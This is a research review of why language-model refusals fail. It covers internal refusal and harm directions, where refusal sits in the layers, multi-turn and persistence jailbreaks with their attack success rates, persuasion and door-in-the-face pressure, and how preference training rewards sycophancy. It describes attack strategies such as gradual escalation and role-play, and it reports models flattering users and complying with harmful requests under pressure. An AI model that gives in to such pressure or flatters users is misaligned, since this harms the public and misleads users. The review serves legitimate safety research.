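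The gap also appears outside dangerous requests. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often answer questions that have no valid answer, even though the problem is detectable in their activations. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such questions had an average similarity of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction.

Some failures do begin with harm detection. *HARC* (2026) reports that some classes of attack weaken the harm signal and others weaken the refusal signal, in both cases before the model writes anything. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the transcript alone, but the two problems need different fixes, since more training on what counts as harmful would do little for a model that already detects the harm.

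The two abilities also seem to have different origins. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, using published copies saved during training. Patterns that distinguish moral from neutral text formed early, while the model was still learning to predict text. Instruction training shifted them to a similarity of 0.757 with their earlier form, and preference training and reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged. The finished model's refusal direction was largely new. Its similarity to its nearest counterpart in the base model was only 0.155, about twice what a matched chance comparison would allow.

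Reblitz-Richardson then used 42 matched pairs of requests to test what refusal in OLMo depended on. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal came from outside the moral patterns, and within them refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm. This may not hold for other models. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the sample was too small to draw a conclusion about Qwen. In gpt-oss-20b, which reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning could lead toward or away from refusal, so the model's state at the end of the prompt didn't determine whether it refused.

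### Where refusal sits, and what preference training does to it

The two main parts of each layer in these models are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how much each part contributes to refusal by copying its weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested two pairs of models on up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three test sets. In one pair, copying the feed-forward weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30, and copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the other pair, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 for the feed-forward weights and 5, 0 and 0 for the attention weights.

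The researchers then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, in models with 28 and 32 layers. In five of the six, adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects are not additive. Copying all the feed-forward weights in the first pair also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, which suggests that proper refusals and over-refusals partly share a mechanism.

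Other studies place refusal later in the network. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Weights in the middle layers could determine whether the model refuses, while later layers produce the wording. That would fit two findings. Son and colleagues found that their two refusal directions agreed best between a quarter and halfway through the network, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found the largest changes near the end. However, the studies used different models, and nobody has shown that their findings reflect stages of one process.

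None of this isolates the effect of preference training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closer in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating good answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and a preference method called ORPO. Like direct preference optimisation, ORPO learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table gives each model's attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial prompts, followed by its over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

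| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training gave the strongest resistance to these single-turn attacks in all three models, but it didn't consistently concentrate refusal in fewer components. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after plain imitation, and one feed-forward layer did after imitation with reasoning. Preference training spread the effect over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both plain imitation and preference training. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effect after every training method.

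The results differ slightly when the refusal signal is measured by layer. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers after both plain imitation and preference training, but rose gradually across layers after training with reasoning. By this measure, preference training concentrates the signal more than training with reasoning does, and about as much as plain imitation. This gives little support to the idea that learning from preferences makes refusal unusually fragile.

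The experiment doesn't settle the question for RLHF. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem left out RLHF and other methods that learn from answers the model generates during training, because the changing data would have made the comparison less clear. Their preference-trained models were also trained on fewer prompts, about 11,000 instead of 20,000. Pushing the imitation-trained Llama towards refusal cut its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, which the researchers attribute to overlap between safety and general abilities. In such a model, a change in refusal after an intervention may partly reflect general damage.

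All the work that locates refusal is also limited by model size, since most of the models studied have between seven and nine billion parameters. The interventions require access to weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Larger commercial models may organise refusal differently.

### What changes over a conversation

Most of these experiments use single requests, so they can't show what happens inside a model as a user keeps pressing. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that approach prohibited content gradually. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gone through RLHF, and a version hardened with extra training against single-turn attacks. Automated conversations succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against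 the hardened one. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had succeeded against the hardened model 3.8% of the time on average.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell a model's activations on harmful answers from those on harmless ones, using 2,400 single exchanges of each kind. The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new single exchanges. The researchers then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received, while keeping the answer's wording fixed.

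The share of the answer's tokens that the classifiers labelled harmful tended to fall as the number of included turns grew. In most of the conversations, it dropped sharply once a single earlier exchange was present. It rose again when a direct request for the same content replaced the conversation. The answer's words were the same in each case, so the difference in activations came from what preceded them.

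The model's own replies contributed to this unevenly. Hiding the earlier ones raised the harmful share in some conversations and made little difference in others. This partly supports the mixture model's prediction that a model's concessions make further compliance more likely. Presenting the whole conversation as one user message barely changed the results, so these two models gave no special weight to text marked as their own.

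The evidence comes from only five conversations, all of them successful attacks. One concerned making an illegal drug, and none concerned a chemical or biological weapon. The classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, so a lower harmful share could mean that the model no longer encoded the answer as harmful, or that activations in a long conversation differ for other reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these possibilities.

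By contrast, in a larger study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude that the attacks they tested don't work by hiding harm from the model. They ran three automated attack methods against three models of seven to nine billion parameters, in conversations of up to ten turns, and measured how well a harm direction separated harmful conversations from innocent ones. Separation improved as the conversations went on and was best when the model had the full history. They used the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones as a stand-in for refusal, and the harm direction was only weakly similar to it.

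The two results can both be right. Husieva and Alvarez read the activations at the end of the user's message and learned their best-performing directions from whole conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues read the model's answer with classifiers trained on single exchanges. Harm may stay visible throughout a conversation but look different from harm in a single request, in which case refusal learned from single requests would respond to it weakly. Husieva and Alvarez also mention a simpler explanation for the improved separation, which is that later messages may ask for harmful things more openly. Their study is correlational, so it can't show that the weak link to refusal caused the attacks to succeed.

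A third possibility is that the model drifts away from its usual assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, as they played 275 roles and as they behaved normally. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

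Lu and colleagues tested whether such drift makes a model less safe. They created 2,750 opening exchanges that put the model at varying distances from its usual assistant persona, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance would account for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, as the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant persona. In a separate test on attacks that assign the model a persona, keeping the activations within their normal range cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, which suggests that the link is at least partly causal.

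Drift is a weaker explanation for failures under repeated technical questions. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just said, with little sign that repeated messages gradually shifted it. How-to questions also tended to keep models in the assistant persona, and a request for synthesis instructions resembles those questions more than a therapy conversation.

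None of the three conversation studies isolated the effect of a refusal on later answers, so they did not test the mixture model's prediction about repeated refusals.

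## Controlled experiments with persistent and flattering users

To measure how often users get an unsafe answer by persisting, researchers run many conversations with the same request and the same kind of user, and judge every answer. Measurements inside a model can't show this, though they can suggest why a refusal might weaken. In small open models, safe answers become much rarer under sustained pressure. The cause is harder to identify, because chance, earlier concessions and a learned tendency to please the user can all lead to the same unsafe answer.

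### Fifty-one answers to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis ran the longest of these conversations. They tested three models with openly available weights and 3 to 26 billion parameters: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building a weapon. They described the requests only in these general terms to limit misuse.

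A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side had a more capable model. The simulated user pursued a fixed harmful goal through persistence, without disguised text or an assigned persona. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

In the short experiment, the model wrote two answers to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two replies to each answer, and both sides kept branching this way until depth 11, counting messages from both sides. This produced a tree of 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers built ten trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the long experiment they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request, each running to depth 101.

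| Request | Model | Safe at first answer | Safe at depth 11 (6th answer) | Safe at depth 101 (51st answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Weapon | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Weapon | Gemma-4-26B | 100% | 52% | 36% |
| Medical | gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Medical | Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% |

Every first answer to the weapons request was safe. The safe-response rate fell to between 52% and 61% at depth 11, and between 36% and 44% at depth 101. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, about when the model gives its second answer, and slowed later. With Llama, the most resistant of the three models, 56% of the long weapons conversations ended in an unsafe answer, and others may have contained one earlier.

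A more aggressive user could have caused the decline, so Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the user's messages. The share of safe user messages generally rose over the long conversations while the share of safe answers fell, and the gap was clearest after depths 30 to 40. If the model had responded only to the latest message, safer messages should have led to safer answers. The researchers suspect the conversation history affects the answers, because earlier requests and concessions remain in the text the model reads. They are cautious because a follow-up question can look harmless by itself and still pursue a harmful goal.

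The classifier is a weak point in the experiment. Its label doesn't show whether an answer was detailed or correct. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a judge reading a whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly hostile content. If the judge became stricter as the conversation went on, the safe-response rate would fall even if the model's answers got no worse.

### How much luck can explain

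If a model fails on 2% of its answers regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If this fully explained why refusals give way under repeated pressure, fifty messages in one conversation would be no more dangerous than the same request in fifty new conversations.

A constant failure rate can't explain the results in the table, because the safe-response rate would have stayed level. The first-answer rates come from small samples. In the short experiment, each is based on only 20 answers, two from each of ten trees, and 20 safe answers out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. But by the sixth answer, even Llama gave unsafe answers to the weapons request 39% of the time. If its failure rate had been 39% from the start, the chance of 20 safe first answers in a row would have been about 1 in 20,000.

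Chance still affects whether models refuse some requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same decision every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, decisions varied on 5.1% of requests at the lowest temperature and 23.6% at the highest. These figures include changes from refusal to a partial answer as well as to full compliance, so they overstate how often a user would get everything they asked for.

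The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones. A stricter measure counted a request as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed. By that measure, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests containing obviously dangerous words also tended to get more consistent decisions. Repetition may therefore be less effective for a plain request for weapon instructions than for the average harmful request.

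The 64% figure assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of succeeding. If 2% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, refusals would still fail 2% of the time on average, but repeating a request fifty times would make no difference. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so the average failure rate from single-turn tests can't predict on its own how often repeated requests will succeed.

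Larsen's results also show that measured rates can depend on the judge model. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers both labelled, but for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with varying decisions was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Salmani and Lewis used one judge throughout, so their comparisons are consistent but don't show how much the rates depend on that choice.

Developers can reduce the part of the problem that comes from random sampling. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a method that, for the requests it identifies, always returns the model's most probable answer, a refusal, instead of sampling a new answer each time. As the temperature rises, the chance of at least one non-refusal in ten tries grows far more slowly with this method than with ordinary sampling. The method alone would not help in a conversation that had made compliance the most probable answer.

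### When one failure leads to the next

Salmani and Lewis continued each conversation after the first unsafe answer, so their safe-response rates also reflect how long a model stayed unsafe once it had failed. A falling rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's refusals weakened before they first failed.

For gpt-oss-20b and the weapons request, the rate of safe answers fell from 100% at the first answer to 55% at the sixth and 38% at the 51st. If every answer after the first unsafe one is also unsafe, the early fall implies that a conversation has about an 11% risk of failing for the first time at each answer. If that risk had stayed constant, fewer than 1% of answers would have been safe at the 51st. Since 38% were, either the model sometimes returned to safe answers or some conversations were much less likely to fail than others.

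A simple model that allows recovery fits better. If 14% of safe answers lead to an unsafe one next, and 9% of unsafe answers lead back to a safe one, the safe-response rate would be 55% at the sixth answer and 38% at the 51st. The two probabilities were chosen to match two figures, so the fit proves nothing about the real process, but the model shows that the rate can fall steeply even if the risk after a safe answer never changes. In this model the rate levels off after about 20 answers. Salmani and Lewis describe a slower, longer decline, which suggests that resistance may also have weakened gradually.

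Both versions assume that an unsafe answer makes another more likely. This fits the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, in which a concession becomes evidence for the ill-behaved component. The model also predicts that repeated firm refusals make later answers safer. The weapons conversations all began with safe answers, which seems to count against this prediction, but those answers may not have been firm refusals. A safe answer could offer general information or sympathy that the user can build on.

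Measuring the time to the first unsafe answer would help separate these possibilities. If the risk of a first failure stays level from turn to turn in conversations that have been safe so far, luck and lasting failures may be enough to explain the decline. If the risk rises, persistence is probably weakening the refusal itself. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests measure both this time and how often a model recovers after partly complying.

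Neither measure would show which part of the conversation causes the change. Larsen measures chance variation without any conversation, while Salmani and Lewis let the number of messages, the user's arguments and the model's earlier answers all change together. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by filling a long conversation with harmless text before making the request.

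### The effect of an earlier refusal

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in short conversations. Each model received the same request either at the start of a conversation or after refusing a larger version of it. The 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism, so they were awkward for a chatbot but not hazardous.

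The earlier refusal made some models less likely to comply, as the mixture model predicted, but made others more likely to comply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version. Compliance also rose in three other Anthropic models, by 13.7 to 25.8 percentage points. It fell by 15.5 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by 16.0 in Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 23.0 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining two models showed no clear change.

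In Jordan's control conditions, all nine models complied less with the later request after first answering a harmless question on the same topic. One earlier exchange therefore isn't enough to weaken refusal, though this is little evidence about the effect of fifty. Compliance was also lower after a model had refused a request on an unrelated topic than after it had refused the larger version of the same request, so the models were responding partly to the user's apparent willingness to ask for less.

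The gains did not carry over to requests from public test collections. Jordan repeated the experiment on six models, using requests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and excluding the most harmful ones. No model became significantly more compliant after an earlier refusal, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. Many of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests to explain the same topic, the models always complied with 263 of them.

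That result suggests the models' refusals depended more on what the answer would let a person do than on its subject. Synthesis instructions are usable content, so the large gain on Opus 5's opinions is a poor guide to how models would respond to a weapons request. At most, the experiment shows that an earlier refusal can strengthen or weaken the next one, depending on the model and the request.

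Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues on real attack attempts, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the model's first answer was a refusal. This difference doesn't show that the initial refusal made the attacks fail, because models probably refuse first in the cases they already handle best.

### How preference training can reward agreement

Users can also put social pressure on a model by flattering it, expressing disappointment or appealing to trust. The model might give in because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or its own rules. Preference training plausibly contributes to this tendency, since it rewards answers people like.

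In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but they had also had other training, so these results alone couldn't show what caused the sycophancy.

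The researchers therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

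Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

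Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced other kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed. Anthropic based the reward model on human judgements about helpfulness and AI judgements about harmlessness, so any reward for pleasing the user could have come from people, while the reward for refusing came largely from AI feedback.

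Newer evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than this account may imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, note that agreement is often right, as when the user's claim is true. They compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets, including the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to represent diverse values across five countries.

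The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was still 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in the third dataset, where people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The bias towards flattery in human feedback therefore depends on who the raters are, what they are judging and what instructions they receive.

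Even a weak preference can have a larger effect once training optimises for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula for the optimum that applies to suppressed answers. Suppose agreeing with a false claim earns β more reward than correcting it, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7. If the reference model agreed 30% of the time, the trained model would agree 54% of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the trained model would agree 2.7% of the time. The effect in percentage points is largest when the reference model is reasonably likely to give either response.

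Shapira and colleagues show that training can increase agreement even when corrections earn higher rewards on average. Because the formula raises e to the power of the reward, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary corrections, and a developer who checked only the averages would miss this. In their experiments, gaps in reward between agreement and correction were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

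The same mathematics allows two outcomes for refusals. If a model almost never complies with weapons requests, a small reward for complying has little probability to amplify, and the reward model should also favour refusing. But if a user expresses trust or disappointment, a friendly answer might score better, which would reduce the advantage of refusing. This would be an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. Researchers would have to test refusal itself to find out which effect is larger.

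Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers. The models' error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. A developer could therefore increase sycophancy unintentionally by making a chatbot warmer.

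### Pressure on answers compared with pressure on refusals

Most sycophancy experiments test whether a model abandons a correct answer or endorses a user's opinion. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times. With reasoning turned off, the models adopted the user's position in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, compared with 29.7% for difficult logic puzzles and 77.0% for personal choices.

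Much of the models' apparent sycophancy was uncertainty about the answer. Among the difficult puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about those they couldn't reliably solve, but in only 3.5% of conversations about those they could. When two of the models were also tested with maximum reasoning, they solved almost all of the puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

A refused request is more like the study's questions about contested policies. No calculation can prove the user wrong in either case, so the model's resistance depends on whether its training covers the case. On the policy questions, xAI's Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. If trained refusals vary as much, testing one company's models will reveal little about another's.

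In the study, emotional pressure worked no better than plain repetition. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with emotional wording and 12.9% with faulty arguments. The results may differ for requests that models would normally refuse. Jordan describes an experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 126,000 conversations, in which seven established persuasion techniques raised average compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. Wording may matter more when a model has the answer but has been trained to withhold it than when it is judging whether the answer is correct.

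Experiments also differed in when models gave way. Yang and colleagues found that 84.0% of the concessions still in place at the end had already appeared after the first push, and they conclude that a model that withstands the first challenge usually holds out for the rest of the conversation. But their conversations ended after three pushes. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) repeated the same pressure for ten turns after GPT-4o had made a correct clinical decision. The first change typically came around the fourth to sixth round, so a test that stopped after three rounds would have missed most of these changes.

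Those ten-turn conversations also show why the final answer can be misleading. Simple disagreement changed GPT-4o's decision most often, in 22.7% of cases, but the model usually returned to its original answer soon afterwards. Pressing for a specific wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer.

### Training a model to flatter

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) provide the most direct test of the link between sycophancy and refusal. They trained three Qwen3.5 base models to imitate equal numbers of sycophantic answers and ordinary instruction examples. They then gave the models 296 clearly harmful requests, once in plain form and once with added text that demanded compliance and applied social pressure through praise, trust, dependence or disappointment.

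The researchers also tested a way to retain refusal. They identified an internal pattern that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones, and added it artificially during the same training. The model could then produce the sycophantic training answers with less change to its weights, so it should have been less sycophantic once the researchers removed the added pattern after training.

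| Model | Form of request | Refusals before training | After sycophancy training | After training with the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | plain | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | with pressure | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | plain | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | with pressure | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | plain | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | with pressure | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

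Sycophancy training reduced refusal under pressure by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. In the two larger models, refusal without pressure also fell by 8 to 9 points, so about 17 and 19 points of their drops were specific to pressure.

Before sycophancy training, all three models refused more often under pressure than without it, possibly because they treated insistent pleading as a sign that something was wrong with the request. After the training taught them to respond to pressure by pleasing the user, the two larger models refused less often under pressure than without it.

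Some of the loss may have causes other than sycophancy. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on apparently harmless examples can also weaken refusal, and their comparison with models that hadn't been fine-tuned doesn't separate that effect from the effect of sycophantic answers. Training another copy on independent answers to the same prompts would separate the two. The added text combined emotional appeals with an explicit demand to comply, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

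The countermeasure restored most of the refusals under pressure that sycophancy training had removed. It recovered 78 of 82 in the largest model, or about 95%, and 43 of 75 in the middle model. A request-by-request comparison supports the result for the largest model. Of the 235 requests that both trained versions refused in plain form, 54 got harmful help under pressure only from the version without the countermeasure, and none got it only from the version with the countermeasure.

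Reducing sycophancy did not reliably make the models refuse plain harmful requests more often. At a weaker setting of the countermeasure, the largest model's sycophantic answers fell from 345 to 131 out of 400, but its refusals of these requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. Supplying random internal patterns could match or exceed the countermeasure's gains on plain requests. In the smallest model, the countermeasure raised refusals well above their original level, so it probably did more than block the learning of flattery. The researchers describe some settings as exploratory, and the recovery figures come from selected versions of each model.

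These results suggest that sycophancy plays a limited role in failures under pressure. A model can be sycophantic and still refuse most plain harmful requests, but learning to please users can make its refusals easier to overcome when the user appeals to that habit. The Qwen models were base models that had learned sycophancy by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect ordinary RLHF produces. It also placed all the pressure in a single message, with no earlier refusal or concession.

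## How commercial models compare in outside tests

Most controlled experiments on persistence used small open models, or requests much milder than asking for weapon instructions. Commercial models are usually larger, many of them reason before they answer, and their developers can spend far more on safety. In one study of 15 commercial models, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the most resistant model and 88% against the least. Companies routinely use preference training to build chatbots, so it is unlikely to explain such a wide range on its own.

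### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models (ones customers can use but can't download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The study comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products.

Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could respond to the model's answers and change approach. Cisco ran 6,986 of these attacks, about 466 per model, in 1,456 conversations. Conley and Chang group the attacks into five main strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation, so the multi-turn results reflect changes in tactics as well as persistence.

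Under Cisco's definition, an attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's objective. Conley and Chang took these yes-or-no labels from existing records without rechecking them. They don't report how many labels came from human reviewers or how often reviewers agreed, so their figures don't show whether a model gave detailed or correct instructions or only stopped refusing.

The table gives attack success rates for nine of the 15 models.

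| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
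| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

Some models with similar single-turn results differed widely over multiple turns. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about half a percentage point apart on single prompts, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice Claude's. With about 466 attacks per model, the margins of error on those two multi-turn rates are roughly four and three points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain many of the smaller differences among the seven models with multi-turn rates between 11% and 17%.

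Ratios can misrepresent these changes. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, or 22 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only fourfold, but by 55 points. When a model almost never fails on single prompts, a fairly modest rise can multiply its rate many times.

Each rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. Cisco ran an average of about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share would be about 11% if the successes all fell in the same few conversations, and about 54% if no conversation had more than one.

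### Why Amazon's models did better in conversations

Before this study, Cisco's results had all shown multi-turn attacks succeeding more often than single-turn ones. In November 2025, the company reported on eight open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). They succeeded more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

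Euronews (2025) reported that the tests used 499 conversations of five to ten exchanges, and described the models as forgetting their safety measures the longer a user talks to them. Success rates can't show that the models forgot anything. The measurements inside smaller models suggest that a model can still detect that a request is harmful late in a conversation and answer it anyway.

In the later study, multi-turn attacks didn't always work better than single prompts. Their success rates were higher against at least ten of the 15 closed models, but 26 to 35 percentage points lower against all three of Amazon's Nova models. About a third of single prompts succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, yet it had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study.

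The fall for the Nova models must come largely from differences between the two sets of attacks. The option to continue a conversation can't make a model harder to defeat, because an attacker could always open with one of the single-turn prompts. Cisco's team selected those prompts partly for their high success rates, and many used ready-made manipulation techniques. The Nova models were evidently vulnerable to those techniques and much better at resisting the conversational strategies.

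The same problem affects the models that did worse in conversations. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% combines the effects of persistence and of different attacks. To isolate persistence, testers would have to start from the same request each time and record the model's answer at every turn, as Salmani and Lewis did with small models.

Attack success rates varied more by model than by strategy. Averaged over all models, they ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least resistant models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five strategies, so its high overall rate wasn't due to a weakness against only one.

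### Turning reasoning on

xAI lets customers turn Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning on or off, and Conley and Chang ran both settings through the same tests. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled experiment. With reasoning on, the multi-turn success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%.

The improvement was much larger in conversations, even after allowing for their higher starting rate. Reasoning cut the odds of a successful attack by about 90% in the multi-turn tests and by about 40% in the single-turn tests. Shallow alignment suggests one possible reason, though it can't be tested with Cisco's data. A model that answers immediately has to settle whether to refuse in its first few words, which the whole conversation influences, but if it reasons first, it can work out what the user is really asking for before it begins the answer.

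Conley and Chang treat the two settings as one model with a single option changed, but they describe the difference as an association. xAI may have trained or configured the two settings differently in ways that outsiders can't see. Even with reasoning on, Grok was not one of the safer models, and its multi-turn rate was higher than that of 12 other models in the study.

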